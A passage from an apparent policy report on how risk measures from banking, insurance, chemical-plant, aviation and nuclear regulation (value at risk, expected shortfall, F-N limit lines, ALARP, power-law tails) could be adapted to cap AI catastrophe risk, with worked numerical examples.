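This is less than the 14,000 that the separate figures add up to, as subadditivity requires.

### What regulators chose

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. In 1996 it began to let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital required for their trading. In the 2008 financial crisis, many banks lost far more than this capital could absorb. The Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) blamed several weaknesses in the rules, including that VaR failed to capture tail risk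 and gave banks an incentive to take it. The Committee decided to replace the 99% VaR with a 97.5% ES.

It lowered the confidence level because it considered a 97.5% ES broadly equivalent to a 99% VaR. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two are nearly identical, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. In the running example, the ES is 40,440 deaths and the VaR is 100. How the two measures compare depends on the shape of the tail, so an AI regulator could not assume that the equivalence used in banking would hold.

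The Basel Committee also changed the data that banks use. Models based on recent, calm markets had left banks with too little capital when the crisis began. Under the 2013 proposal, a bank finds the worst 12 months for its present holdings in a history that goes back at least to 2005. Because many of today's market prices have no record that long, the bank uses a smaller set of prices that do, then scales up the result:

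ES = (ES of the smaller set in the stress period) × (current ES of the full set) / (current ES of the smaller set)

If the three figures are $90 million, $40 million and $30 million, the ES for the capital requirement is $120 million.

Supervisors were wary of the banks' assumption that different losses would offset one another, since correlations are unstable in a crisis. The Committee therefore proposed averaging the ES of the whole bank with the sum of the separate figures for interest rates, shares, currencies and other classes of risk. A bank with a total ES of $100 million and separate figures adding up to $160 million would use $130 million. The Committee also excluded securitised products (bundles of loans sold as investments) from the banks' own models, because it doubted that the models could capture their risks. An AI regulator could similarly let developers use their own models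 for ordinary cybercrime, for example, but not for loss of control.

The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework in brief* (2019) confirms the move to ES in the final standard and estimates that the revised rules as a whole would raise market risk capital requirements by 22% on average. The standard published by the Bank for International Settlements requires banks that use their own models to calculate a 97.5% ES daily, for the whole bank and for each trading desk.

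The European Union still uses VaR for insurers. Its Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to cover its losses over one year with 99.5% probability, so it should run out less than once in 200 years. Switzerland's solvency test uses a 99% ES instead. VaR makes some sense for shareholders. They lose their investment if the insurer goes bankrupt, whether it is short by $1 million or $10 billion, so they care mainly about how likely bankruptcy is. Policyholders with unpaid claims also care about how much the insurer is short. People whom an AI catastrophe might kill are in the same position as policyholders, which is a reason to prefer ES to VaR for AI.

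### Catastrophe models

An insurer can't estimate a 1-in-200-year hurricane loss from its own claims, since few insurers have 200 years of records and the buildings they cover have changed. It uses a *catastrophe model* instead. The modeller generates thousands of possible storms, each with a yearly frequency based on weather records and physics, and calculates the wind speed at every insured address. The modeller then uses engineering studies to estimate the likely damage to each type of building, and applies the policy terms to calculate how much the insurer pays.

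The result is a list of events with frequencies and losses, much like Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios. A computer draws events at random to simulate, say, 10,000 possible versions of next year, then sorts these years by loss. The 99.5% VaR is roughly the 50th largest loss, and the 99.5% ES is the average of the 50 largest. The average loss over all 10,000 years is the expected loss, which is the starting point for the premium.

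Insurers usually describe points on the exceedance curve by their *return period*, which is one divided by the yearly probability. In the running example, the return period is about 91 years for 100 or more deaths, about 990 years for 10,000 or more, and 100,000 years for 100 million. A 1-in-200-year loss has a 4.9% chance of happening at least once in ten years. A second could follow at any time, although the term misleads many people into thinking that two can't happen in the same decade.

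Insurers draw two versions of the curve. The *occurrence* curve shows the largest single event of the year, and the *aggregate* curve shows the year's total. California's single-incident floor corresponds to the occurrence curve, on which 300 attacks that each kill 30 people count as 30 deaths, not 9,000. Insurers need both curves because some of their reinsurance (insurance they buy for themselves) pays per event and some pays on the annual total.

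Reinsurance also divides losses by size. A reinsurer might pay only the part of a loss between $1 billion and $2 billion, and its expected payment is the area under the exceedance curve between those two points. These fixed dollar limits are harmless because they are contract terms and aren't used to decide which of two hurricanes is worse.

Much of the credibility of catastrophe models comes from testing them against frequent smaller events. A modeller can check predicted damage against dozens of ordinary storms before trusting the figure for an extreme one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, modelling firms also built terrorism models. Terrorism models are a closer precedent for AI misuse because the frequency of attacks depends on people's intentions and the modellers had to rely heavily on expert judgement.

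### Objections to expected shortfall

Before the Basel review began, Risk.net's *Goodbye VAR?* reported that quantitative analysts thought ES was not much better than VaR.

One objection to ES is that estimating it requires more data about the tail. Suppose an analyst simulates 100,000 years of the running example. On average, one of those years contains the 100-million-death catastrophe, but there is a 37% chance that none does and an 18% chance that two do. The estimated 99% ES would be about 1,090 deaths with no catastrophe, 101,090 with one and 201,090 with two, while the estimated VaR would almost always be 100. A developer has only a handful of actual years to learn from.

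The Basel Committee, by contrast, expected that for banks a 97.5% ES would generally be more stable than a 99% VaR and often less sensitive to extreme outliers. This is plausible for daily trading because, in a year of 250 trading days, the VaR depends on roughly the third-worst day, while the ES averages about the six worst days. But the argument assumes that the worst day is not thousands of times worse than the others, and the running example includes a loss that extreme.

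Banks also find ES harder to *backtest*, or check against later results. To test a 99% VaR, a bank counts the days on which it lost more than the VaR, which should be two or three a year. To test ES, it also has to check whether the average size of the worst losses was right, from very few observations. Regulators proposed to keep testing banks' models with VaR even as they replaced it with ES, which some people found odd, according to Risk.net's *In-depth introduction*. A model could pass that test if it correctly predicted how often large losses occur but predicted only half their actual size.

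A bank can partly solve this problem by testing VaRs at several more extreme confidence levels to assess the tail, because ES is the average of the VaRs at all those levels. Statisticians have also found ways to score forecasts of VaR and ES together, although no scoring rule rewards an honest forecast of ES alone, as one does for VaR.

VaR's main practical advantage over expected shortfall is that it is easier to test, but this hardly matters for AI catastrophes. A developer that correctly estimated a 1% yearly chance of exceeding its VaR would expect to exceed it once a century. If the estimate were wrong and the true chance were 5%, the developer would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without exceeding it. A ten-year record is therefore too short to test either measure meaningfully.

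The last objection is that ES depends too much on the model. In the experts' dispute from the running example, the yearly chance of 100 million deaths was either 0.0001% or 0.0019%. The 99% ES is about 11,090 deaths on the lower estimate and 191,090 on the higher one, while the VaR is 100 on both. VaR is stable here only because it leaves out the thing that the experts disagree about. Still, the objection is a serious one for anyone who wants to enforce a limit, since a developer near the limit could pass by choosing the more optimistic expert. (ES also stops working if the tail is heavy enough for the average harm to be infinite.)

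### Proposals for AI

Two proposals apply these measures to AI, and neither uses data on actual AI incidents. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) suggests using a *lookalike* distribution from a comparable process. An analyst might start with records of how long conventional warehouse robots take to pick items, then add a small chance of an extreme failure to represent AI risk. As records of the AI system accumulate, the analyst re-estimates the distribution and tests whether it still fits.

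The demonstration is an invented delivery company that forecasts demand, picks items in a warehouse and delivers them. Manual picking takes ten units of time on average. AI picking usually takes eight, but has a 2% chance of a much longer delay. Perrier combines the three stages in a simulation that allows for correlations between them:

| Version | Average cost or time | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
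| No AI | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| AI picking only | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| AI at every stage | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |

The company with AI at every stage is the safest of the three by VaR and the riskiest by ES. This clearly shows why the choice of measure matters, but it is little evidence about real AI systems, because Perrier assumed the rare failures. Some of the assumptions are also odd. For example, the "extreme" forecasting error averages 3.74, although ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. In a second simulation, where the company moves between normal operation and various states of failure, the version with AI at every stage is worst on all three measures, including the average.

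The lookalike method should work best for something like warehouse robots, which produce new data every day. For an engineered pandemic or a loss of control, it is unclear which process would be comparable, and there would be no regular incidents to use in correcting a bad choice of process.

Nagaraj and Lee use ES more directly, as a limit on the harm that AI agents may cause. They simulate 500,000 customer sessions in which an agent can move money, with an attacker present in 3% of them. The parameters are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe calibrating them to real deployments as the main unsolved problem. Without safeguards, the 99% VaR is about $17,000 per session and the 99% ES is about $166,000. More human review and better ways to reverse mistakes eventually bring the VaR below a limit of $2,500, but the ES stays above it because a few irreversible transfers of around $80,000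 each keep the average of the tail too high.

The simulation also shows that pooling reduces risk less when agents share a model. A single agent needs a buffer of $2,245 against the recoverable part of its financial losses. With 256 independent agents, the buffer falls to $153 per agent, because their bad sessions rarely coincide. If all 256 run on the same model, it falls only to $782 per agent, because an attack that works on one tends to work on the rest. The size of this roughly fivefold difference depends on invented correlations. It is much more certain that sharing a model increases the buffer needed, which supports the Basel Committee's reluctance to give banks full credit for diversification.

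### Capital can't absorb deaths

A bank calculates expected shortfall (ES) to decide how much capital to hold. It can take more risk if it raises more capital, but capital is expensive, so the bank has a reason to reduce risk even when it is well within the rules. An AI developer can't hold a reserve against deaths, so it can only use ES to compare systems or to check them against a limit. Once a system is within the limit, the limit alone gives the developer no reason to reduce the risk further.

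Part of the financial approach applies to harms that money can repair. A developer could hold capital or buy insurance against the cost of ransomware attacks, and the price would rise with the risk. Nagaraj and Lee include an irrevocable payment among the harms that no buffer can compensate for. This is unconvincing, because a company with enough capital can refund the customer even if it never recovers the money. Their argument is much stronger for leaked medical records, and even stronger for deaths.

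Insurers' confidence levels don't suit AI catastrophes either. A 99.5% standard allows an insurer a 1-in-200 chance of running out of capital each year. That may be tolerable because other companies can take on its customers and a guarantee fund may pay some of the claims. Nobody can offer a similar remedy to the victims of a pandemic, so a developer that adopted the 99.5% standard would be applying a judgement about tolerable bankruptcy risk to a harm that can't be remedied in the same way.

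Nagaraj and Lee conclude that irreversible harm has to be prevented rather than covered by capital, for example by removing an agent's ability to make certain transfers. They prove that no amount of review or reversal can meet a sufficiently strict ES limit, but the proof assumes that review never stops an irreversible action. In their simulation, where reviewers do catch most of the harmful actions they examine, about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still end in an irreversible loss, or about 660 losses a year at a million sessions a year.

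## Limits on accident frequency and deaths in industrial safety

The operator of a chemical plant can't hold a reserve to cover deaths either, so safety regulators limit the accidents themselves. For each number of deaths, they set a maximum frequency for accidents that kill at least that many people. These limits form a line on a graph. A plant meets the criterion if its whole exceedance curve stays on or below that line, whereas a severity floor uses only one point on the curve.

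### From Farmer's curve to F-N limits

The approach began with nuclear power. In the 1960s regulators judged a reactor mainly by whether it could withstand a short list of "design basis" accidents. The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer thought this arbitrary, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1967 he proposed analysing "a spectrum of events with associated probabilities and associated consequences". He measured consequences by the release of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid, and drew a curve showing the largest acceptable release at each probability.

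*Limit Lines for Risk* (Cox and Baybutt, 1982) points out that Farmer's curve applies to each accident sequence separately. (This is not the Cox who criticised risk matrices.) Suppose the curve allows a release of a given size once in 10,000 years. If a reactor had 50 different faults, each causing such a release once in 20,000 years, every fault would meet the limit, but the reactor would have a release every 400 years on average. An exceedance curve avoids this problem because it adds the frequencies of all the faults before comparing them with the limit.

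Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) instead interpret Farmer's line as a probability density, from which an analyst can calculate the expected release that the line permits. For a real reactor, Okrent (1975) took the density g(c) from a detailed analysis of its faults and calculated the yearly release as ∫ c·g(c) dc, the continuous version of the expected-harm sum.

British and Dutch regulators apply their limits to the exceedance curve and measure harm in deaths. The general form is

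F(N) ≤ C / N^α

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, C is the frequency allowed for one or more deaths, and α sets how quickly the allowance shrinks as accidents get deadlier. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight line with slope −α.

### The Dutch line

For hazardous installations in the Netherlands, C is 0.001 and α is 2, according to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*. The South Holland provincial executive uses the same line in its policy rule, *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023). This line allows an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, 100 or more once in 10 million years, and 1,000 or more once in a billion years. For transport routes, the allowed frequencies per kilometre are ten times as high.

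An invented plant with three possible accidents shows how to read the line. All frequencies are per million years:

| Deaths | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of at least this many deaths | Dutch line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 5.06 | 6.94 | Below |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.156 | Below |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00625 | Above |

The plant's curve falls in steps, so an analyst only has to check it at the three death tolls. It crosses the line at 400 deaths, so the plant exceeds the criterion, even though the 400-death accident contributes only about 6% of the plant's expected deaths. The 12-death accident contributes 88%.

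Exceeding the line does not make a plant illegal. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, explains that group risk has only an orientation value, not a hard legal norm. In South Holland, officials who find a plant above the line repeat the calculation without the workers at certain neighbouring hazardous sites. If the risk is still above the line, they repeat it with extra safety measures and the safest version of the design. If it remains above the line, they decide whether to accept the plant anyway.

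A national law that took effect in 2024 replaced the general group-risk test with zones around each site for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. South Holland kept the group-risk calculation because it has a lot of industry close to many people.

### The British limit and ALARP

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a single point instead of a line. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch line is 500 times stricter for such accidents, allowing one in 2.5 million years, but that line is only a reference value.

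HSE based its figure on a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames. Reports estimated the risk that major accidents at the industrial installations there posed to people living nearby. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and describes its limits as guidelines to interpret with common sense. HSE still publishes the document as a description of the approach its inspectors use.

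There are also limits on the risk to any one person. HSE sets the limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and regards a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A site within the limit therefore still has to make improvements, which a limit on expected shortfall alone would not require.

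The consultancy Risktec describes how the rule tightens as risk rises. Near the bottom of the tolerable region, an operator may refuse an improvement that costs more than it is worth, but near the top it may refuse only if the improvement is impracticable or its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the benefit. Suppose accidents at a plant near the top would kill an average of 0.01 people a year for 30 years, and a new valve would prevent 80% of those deaths. The valve would save 0.24 lives, worth £480,000 at an illustrative £2 million each. If the valve cost £600,000, its cost would exceed the benefit but would hardly be grossly disproportionate, so the operator should install it. If it cost £10 million, the operator could probably refuse.

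The test can also give extra weight to large accidents. Legal guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which covers major accident hazards, says that a judgement of gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". However, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states that HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, which is a concern only because many people could die together, though operators should make the cheaper improvements voluntarily.

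### What the slope means

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2 it must be 100 times rarer. If both lines start at the British limit of one accident with 50 or more deaths every 5,000 years, a slope of −1 allows an accident with 500 or more deaths once every 50,000 years, while a slope of −2 allows one every 500,000 years.

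TU Delft calls a slope of −1 risk neutral and a slope of −2 risk averse. These labels are accurate for a plant with only one possible accident. Frequency times deaths is the same everywhere on a line with slope −1, as Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines*, so the line limits expected deaths. On a line with slope −2, frequency times the *square* of deaths is constant, which matches the power-law weight with an exponent of 2. This line allows fewer expected deaths as the accident gets larger. Under the Dutch line, a plant with one possible accident may cause an expected 0.0001 deaths a year if the accident kills ten people, but only 0.000001 if it kills 1,000.

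The Netherlands does not apply this aversion everywhere. The thesis *How safe is safe enough?* observes that cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences give every death the same weight, however many people die together. There may be a reason to treat a flood that kills a thousand people differently from an explosion that kills a thousand, but it would have to be something other than the number of deaths.

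### Aviation and nuclear power

Aircraft regulators sort failures by severity and set a lower maximum probability for each more severe class. In European guidance for large aircraft, a "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, may happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which could kill or seriously injure a few people on board, and once in a billion hours for a "catastrophic" one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that American guidance from 1988 also set a limit of one in a billion for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

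Regulators arrived at one in a billion by dividing up a total. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could have a hundredth of that tenth:

(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

This is a sensible way to keep many small allowances from adding up to a large risk, although the figure of 100 was an assumption. The top class, catastrophic, still has no upper bound on deaths, so the same limit applies to the loss of an aircraft with 20 people on board as to the loss of one with 500.

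Nuclear regulators often limit the frequency of events that come before any deaths. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's working benchmarks are one accident with serious damage to the reactor core in 10,000 years of operation, and one large early release of radioactive material in 100,000 years. To meet both, a reactor at the core damage benchmark would need its containment and other defences to prevent a large early release in at least nine out of ten such accidents. Core damage resembles a capability tier in that it is an intermediate step that experts can study more easily than the final death toll, but most developers set no maximum frequency for their tiers.

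Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. In aviation, for example, no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. AI developers would struggle to offer similar guarantees because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, they don't have a complete blueprint of how their models work.

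### An AI system against the plant limits

The system in the running example has a 1.101% yearly chance of killing 50 or more people, which is 55 times the British limit. To compare the rest of its curve, an analyst has to extend the British point into a line, and HSE leaves the choice of method to a separate technical report. A slope of −1 gives F(N) ≤ 0.01/N:

| Deaths | Chance of at least this many | British line, slope −1 | Times over | Dutch line | Times over |
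|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.101% | 1 in 10,000 | 110 | 1 in 10 million | 110,100 |
| 10,000 | 0.101% | 1 in 1 million | 1,010 | 1 in 100 billion | 101 million |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 1 in 10 billion | 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 100 trillion |

The last row extends the lines far beyond their intended use. South Holland's published points stop at 1,000 deaths, and nobody could show that an AI system's yearly chance of doing anything is below 1 in 10¹⁹. Some limit lines have a cut-off, such as a number of deaths beyond which no probability is acceptable. Using a cut-off would be more honest than demanding an impossible proof, but a regulator who applied it strictly could never approve a system that could conceivably cause that many deaths.

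A more basic problem is that each limit applies to a single site. If 1,000 British sites were all exactly at the limit, the country would average one accident with at least 50 deaths every five years. If each of the world's roughly 440 power reactors were at the American benchmark, a core damage accident would occur about every 23 years on average. An AI model used worldwide can carry as much risk as a whole industry, even if it is legally one product.

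Suppose a regulator therefore gave the AI system the combined allowance of 1,000 British sites. On the line with slope −1, it would pass easily at 100 deaths, exceed the limit by only 1% at 10,000, and reach 100 times the limit at 100 million. With the allowance of 1,000 Dutch sites, it would exceed the limit at all three points, by factors of 110, 101,000 and 100 billion. The choice of 1,000 sites is arbitrary, and it changes every result by a factor of 1,000.

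The Dutch constant has the number of sites built into it, at least on one reconstruction. TU Delft describes a national limit proposed by Dutch flood safety advisers, under which expected deaths plus *k* standard deviations may not exceed 100β a year. The factor β is smaller for risks that people do not choose and that bring them little benefit. Spreading the national limit over n independent sites gives

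C = (100β / (k√n))²

With β = 0.03, k = 3 and n = 1,000, C is 0.001, the value in the Dutch line. For a single source of risk, C would be 1. A regulator who applied the Dutch line unchanged to an AI model would in effect assume that the country had 1,000 independent sources of similar risk.

Limits on individual risk fail in the opposite direction because they don't measure total deaths. If the running example's 1,011 expected deaths a year were spread evenly over eight billion people, each person's yearly chance of death would be about 1 in 7.9 million. HSE would call that individual risk broadly acceptable, even though the system's risk is far above the limit for large accidents. TU Delft makes the same point with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing someone through a technical fault. A thousand such cars would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year and 10 million would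 cause 100, but the risk from each car is the same.

An AI regulator would have to start with a total limit for the whole industry or population and then divide it among developers, whose risks may not be independent.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

Dividing a total requires a rule that gives the same verdict whether risks are judged separately or together. Limit lines don't provide one, according to Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*. The proof is set out in Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. It starts by measuring how far a system's curve F(n) is above or below a line C(n):

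v = the largest value of F(n)/C(n) over all n

If v = 1, the system's curve just touches the line. If v is above 1, the curve crosses the line somewhere and the system is intolerable.

Evans and Verlander require that if two systems are each just tolerable, the two combined should also be just tolerable against the sum of their limits. They give a counterexample in which each system's limit is 1/n accidents a year with n or more deaths. System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100, so both are just tolerable (v = 1). Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.2, and 0.01 with 100 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.02. The larger ratio of frequency to limit is 0.55, so the combined system appears to be well within its limit rather than just tolerable.

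The gap is wide enough to reverse a verdict. If both systems have 80% more accidents, each fails alone but the pair passes:

| System | Accidents a year | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, 10 deaths | 0.18 | 0.1 | Fails |
| System 2, 100 deaths | 0.018 | 0.01 | Fails |
| Both, 10 or more deaths | 0.198 | 0.2 | Passes |
| Both, 100 or more deaths | 0.018 | 0.02 | Passes |

System 1 never has an accident that kills 100 people, so its allowance for such accidents goes unused, and System 2 can use it when the systems are combined. A company with two intolerable plants could therefore have them judged tolerable if a regulator assessed them as one and added their limits. Two tolerable plants cannot become intolerable under this rule, because if each curve is below its own limit line, the sum of the curves is below the sum of the lines.

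Evans and Verlander also object that the verdict depends only on the point where a curve is highest relative to the line. Under the British line with slope −1, a plant whose only possible accident would kill 50 people and happen once every 4,900 years on average fails narrowly, with 0.0102 expected deaths a year. A second plant, whose curve touches the line at 50, 500 and 5,000 deaths, passes, although it has 0.028 expected deaths a year and could have a far worse accident.

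Their alternative is to minimise *expected disutility*, which is Kaplan and Garrick's weighted average with weights for how bad each accident is. It is consistent because the scores of separate systems add up. If disutility is the number of deaths, each system in the table scores 1.8 against a limit of 1, and together they score 3.6 against a limit of 2, so they fail whether they are assessed separately or together. The method can also give large accidents extra weight.

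The proof is convincing, but limit lines can still be useful. HSE acknowledges that the F-N method has drawbacks but calls it a helpful tool "if used sensibly". The inconsistency matters little when a line only prompts a closer look at a single plant, as in South Holland, but it matters much more if regulators use the line to divide a shared allowance among companies.

One advantage of straight limit lines over severity floors is that multiplying every death toll by λ doesn't change how systems rank by v, because it multiplies every system's v by λ^α. With a cut-off at a fixed number of deaths, the ranking could change.

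### The dispute over catastrophe aversion

Choosing between slopes of −1 and −2, or between weights, requires deciding whether 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. TU Delft attributes the steeper slope to the public's aversion to large accidents. South Holland gives the more practical reason of preventing disruption to society. Both reasons are plausible, since a town may not recover from losing 1,000 people in a day, while a country continues to function when the same number die one at a time in road accidents.

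Giving large accidents extra weight can also increase the average number of deaths. A regulator who squared the number of deaths would treat a 1% annual chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to 100 certain deaths a year. The regulator would therefore accept up to 100 deaths a year to avoid that danger, which kills ten people a year on average.

Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) shows that catastrophe aversion can conflict with fairness. Suppose a company must choose between exposing one worker to a 2% chance of death and exposing two workers to independent 1% chances. Expected deaths are 0.02 in both cases, and many people would prefer to share the risk. But sharing it creates a 1 in 10,000 chance that both workers die, which was impossible before. If w(1) and w(2) are the weights of one and two deaths, the scores are

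one worker exposed: 0.02·w(1)

two workers exposed: 0.0198·w(1) + 0.0001·w(2)

The shared risk has the lower score only if w(2) is less than twice w(1). Anyone who prefers the shared risk for reasons of fairness, and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, must therefore give two deaths together less weight than two separate deaths, whereas catastrophe aversion requires giving them more weight.

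Keeney's result shows that a regulator cannot use a single weight on deaths both to promote fairness and to avoid large accidents, but it can handle fairness separately. HSE does this by limiting individual risk, so that a few people don't bear too much of the danger. A regulator with such limits could still give large accidents extra weight without contradiction, if it accepted that the two aims will sometimes conflict.

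In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff draw on several empirical studies to reject the debate's shared premise that some function of the number of deaths, with the right exponent, is a good enough guide to an accident's effect on society. Much of the effect depends on what the accident signals about the future. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to expensive new regulation and lasting public opposition to nuclear power. A train crash that kills dozens may change very little if people think they already understand the danger.

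They recommend replacing such functions with models of an accident's consequences, including public reactions and their costs. This is a strong argument against using N² to predict disruption, but a weaker one about how much deaths should matter, because the public can overreact to a harmless accident or ignore a deadly one. A developer that followed the recommendation would estimate deaths and disruption separately, and could not also square the deaths without counting the disruption twice.

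## When the largest harms dominate the total

Even a developer that counts every death equally, with no extra weight for large accidents, can end up with a total that depends almost entirely on one scenario. In the running example, the 100-million-death catastrophe supplies about 99% of the 1,011 expected deaths a year, and its probability is the hardest of the three to estimate. A tenfold error in each probability would change the total as follows:

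| Scenario with the error | Total if the probability is ten times higher | Total if it is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | 1,020 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 deaths | 1,101 | 1,002 |
| 100 million deaths | 10,011 | 111 |

A team could study the two smaller scenarios for years and barely change its estimate of the total. Raising the largest scenario's probability from 0.001% to 0.01% increases the total to 10,011, and lowering it to 0.0001% reduces the total to 111.

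### Heavy tails

The running example follows a pattern that is common in real disasters. Each time the death toll grows by a factor of 100, the probability falls by a factor of only ten. This is a *power law*, and its simplest form is the Pareto distribution:

P(X ≥ x) = (x/x₀)^−a, for x ≥ x₀

Here x₀ is the smallest harm that the law covers, and the exponent a sets how quickly larger harms become rarer. In the running example a is 0.5, because 100^−0.5 is 1/10. For any factor λ above 1,

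P(X ≥ λx) = λ^−a · P(X ≥ x)

With a = 0.5, a tenfold increase in harm makes an event about 3.2 times rarer, whether the increase is from 100 deaths to 1,000 or from 10 million to 100 million. Rescaling every harm changes x₀ but not a. If two systems have Pareto tails with the same exponent, their exceedance curves never cross in the tail, so their ranking is the same at any severity floor there. If the exponents differ, the curves can cross, and the ranking can then depend on the floor.

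The exponent a also determines which harms contribute most to expected harm. Harms in each tenfold band are ten times larger and 10^a times rarer than those in the band below, so the band contributes 10^(1−a) times as much to expected harm. These contributions shrink as harms get larger only if a is above 1. Otherwise, expected harm is infinite unless something caps the size of the harm.

The next table compares three hypothetical systems, each with a 1% yearly chance of killing at least 100 people. It caps every death toll at a world population of eight billion.

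| Deaths | Expected deaths a year, a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 22 | 2.3 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 68 | 2.3 | 0.065 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 216 | 2.3 | 0.021 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 684 | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 2,162 | 2.3 | 0.002 |
| 1 billion to 8 billion | 5,782 | 2.1 | 0.0006 |
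| Everyone | 8,944 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |
| **Total** | **17,888** | **19.2** | **3.0** |

A floor of 100 deaths does not distinguish between these systems, although their expected deaths differ by a factor of about 6,000. When a = 1.5, the two lowest bands account for 90% of the total and the cap has no visible effect. When a = 0.5, human extinction accounts for half the total, with a yearly probability of about 1 in 900,000.

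The cap makes the mean finite, but it also largely determines the total. For a = 0.5, lowering the cap from eight billion deaths to 800 million would cut the total from 17,888 to about 5,660. If every uncapped death toll doubled, expected deaths would rise by only 41%, because the cap would still limit the largest tolls to eight billion.

### Expected shortfall when the mean is infinite

Expected shortfall (ES) averages the worst cases, so the largest harms can dominate it too. Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that value at risk (VaR) stays finite for a distribution with an infinite mean, but ES can be infinite. Without a cap, the a = 0.5 system has a 99.9% VaR of 10,000 deaths and an infinite ES. With the population cap, its ES is about 17.9 million deaths. When a is above 1, ES in the Pareto tail is a/(a − 1) times the VaR, which is 3 times the VaR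 for a = 1.5 and 11 times for a = 1.1.

A computer simulation would not show that the mean is infinite, because any finite set of results has a finite average. The average keeps growing as the simulation continues. For a = 0.5, simulating ten times as many disasters typically gives an average about ten times as high, so a team's estimate would depend on how many it simulated.

Spreading risk can also make large losses more likely. Chen and Wang review proofs that this happens when the same exposure is divided among several independent Pareto losses with a of 1 or less. With a = 0.5 and no cap, the VaR of ten identical systems at extreme confidence levels is about 100 times the VaR of one. A regulator who added up the ten separate VaRs would underestimate the combined VaR by a factor of about ten.

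### Evidence from pandemics, wars and cyberattacks

There have been too few AI catastrophes to estimate an exponent, so the best evidence comes from harms that AI might make more likely, such as epidemics. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the early months of COVID-19. They fitted a tail to the roughly 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and found an exponent of about 0.62, with a rough 95% range of 0.4 to 1.7. They acknowledge in a footnote that more data could lead to an estimate with a finite mean.

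They also point out that no disease can kill more people than are alive. To allow for this, they transform each death toll Y with

φ(Y) = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

where L is the lower limit of the data and H is the world population. The transformation hardly changes ordinary death tolls but stretches H to infinity. They fit the tail to the stretched data, then convert back to find the true average, which they call the *shadow mean*. Above 200,000 deaths it is 20.1 million per pandemic, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The record is lower because 25 events are too few to include the rarest catastrophes at their proper frequency.

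*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits them as well as a power law. The power-law exponent was 0.344 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths and rose as the cut-off rose, as it would if the data were log-normal. A power law was adequate only for the 21 largest epidemics.

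This is a strong objection to the claim that the mean is infinite, but it gives a developer little reassurance, because a finite mean can depend on the extreme tail nearly as much as an infinite one does. Taken literally, Corral's fitted distribution has a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the historical average of 4.9 million. More than half of the fitted mean comes from impossible epidemics that would kill over eight billion people.

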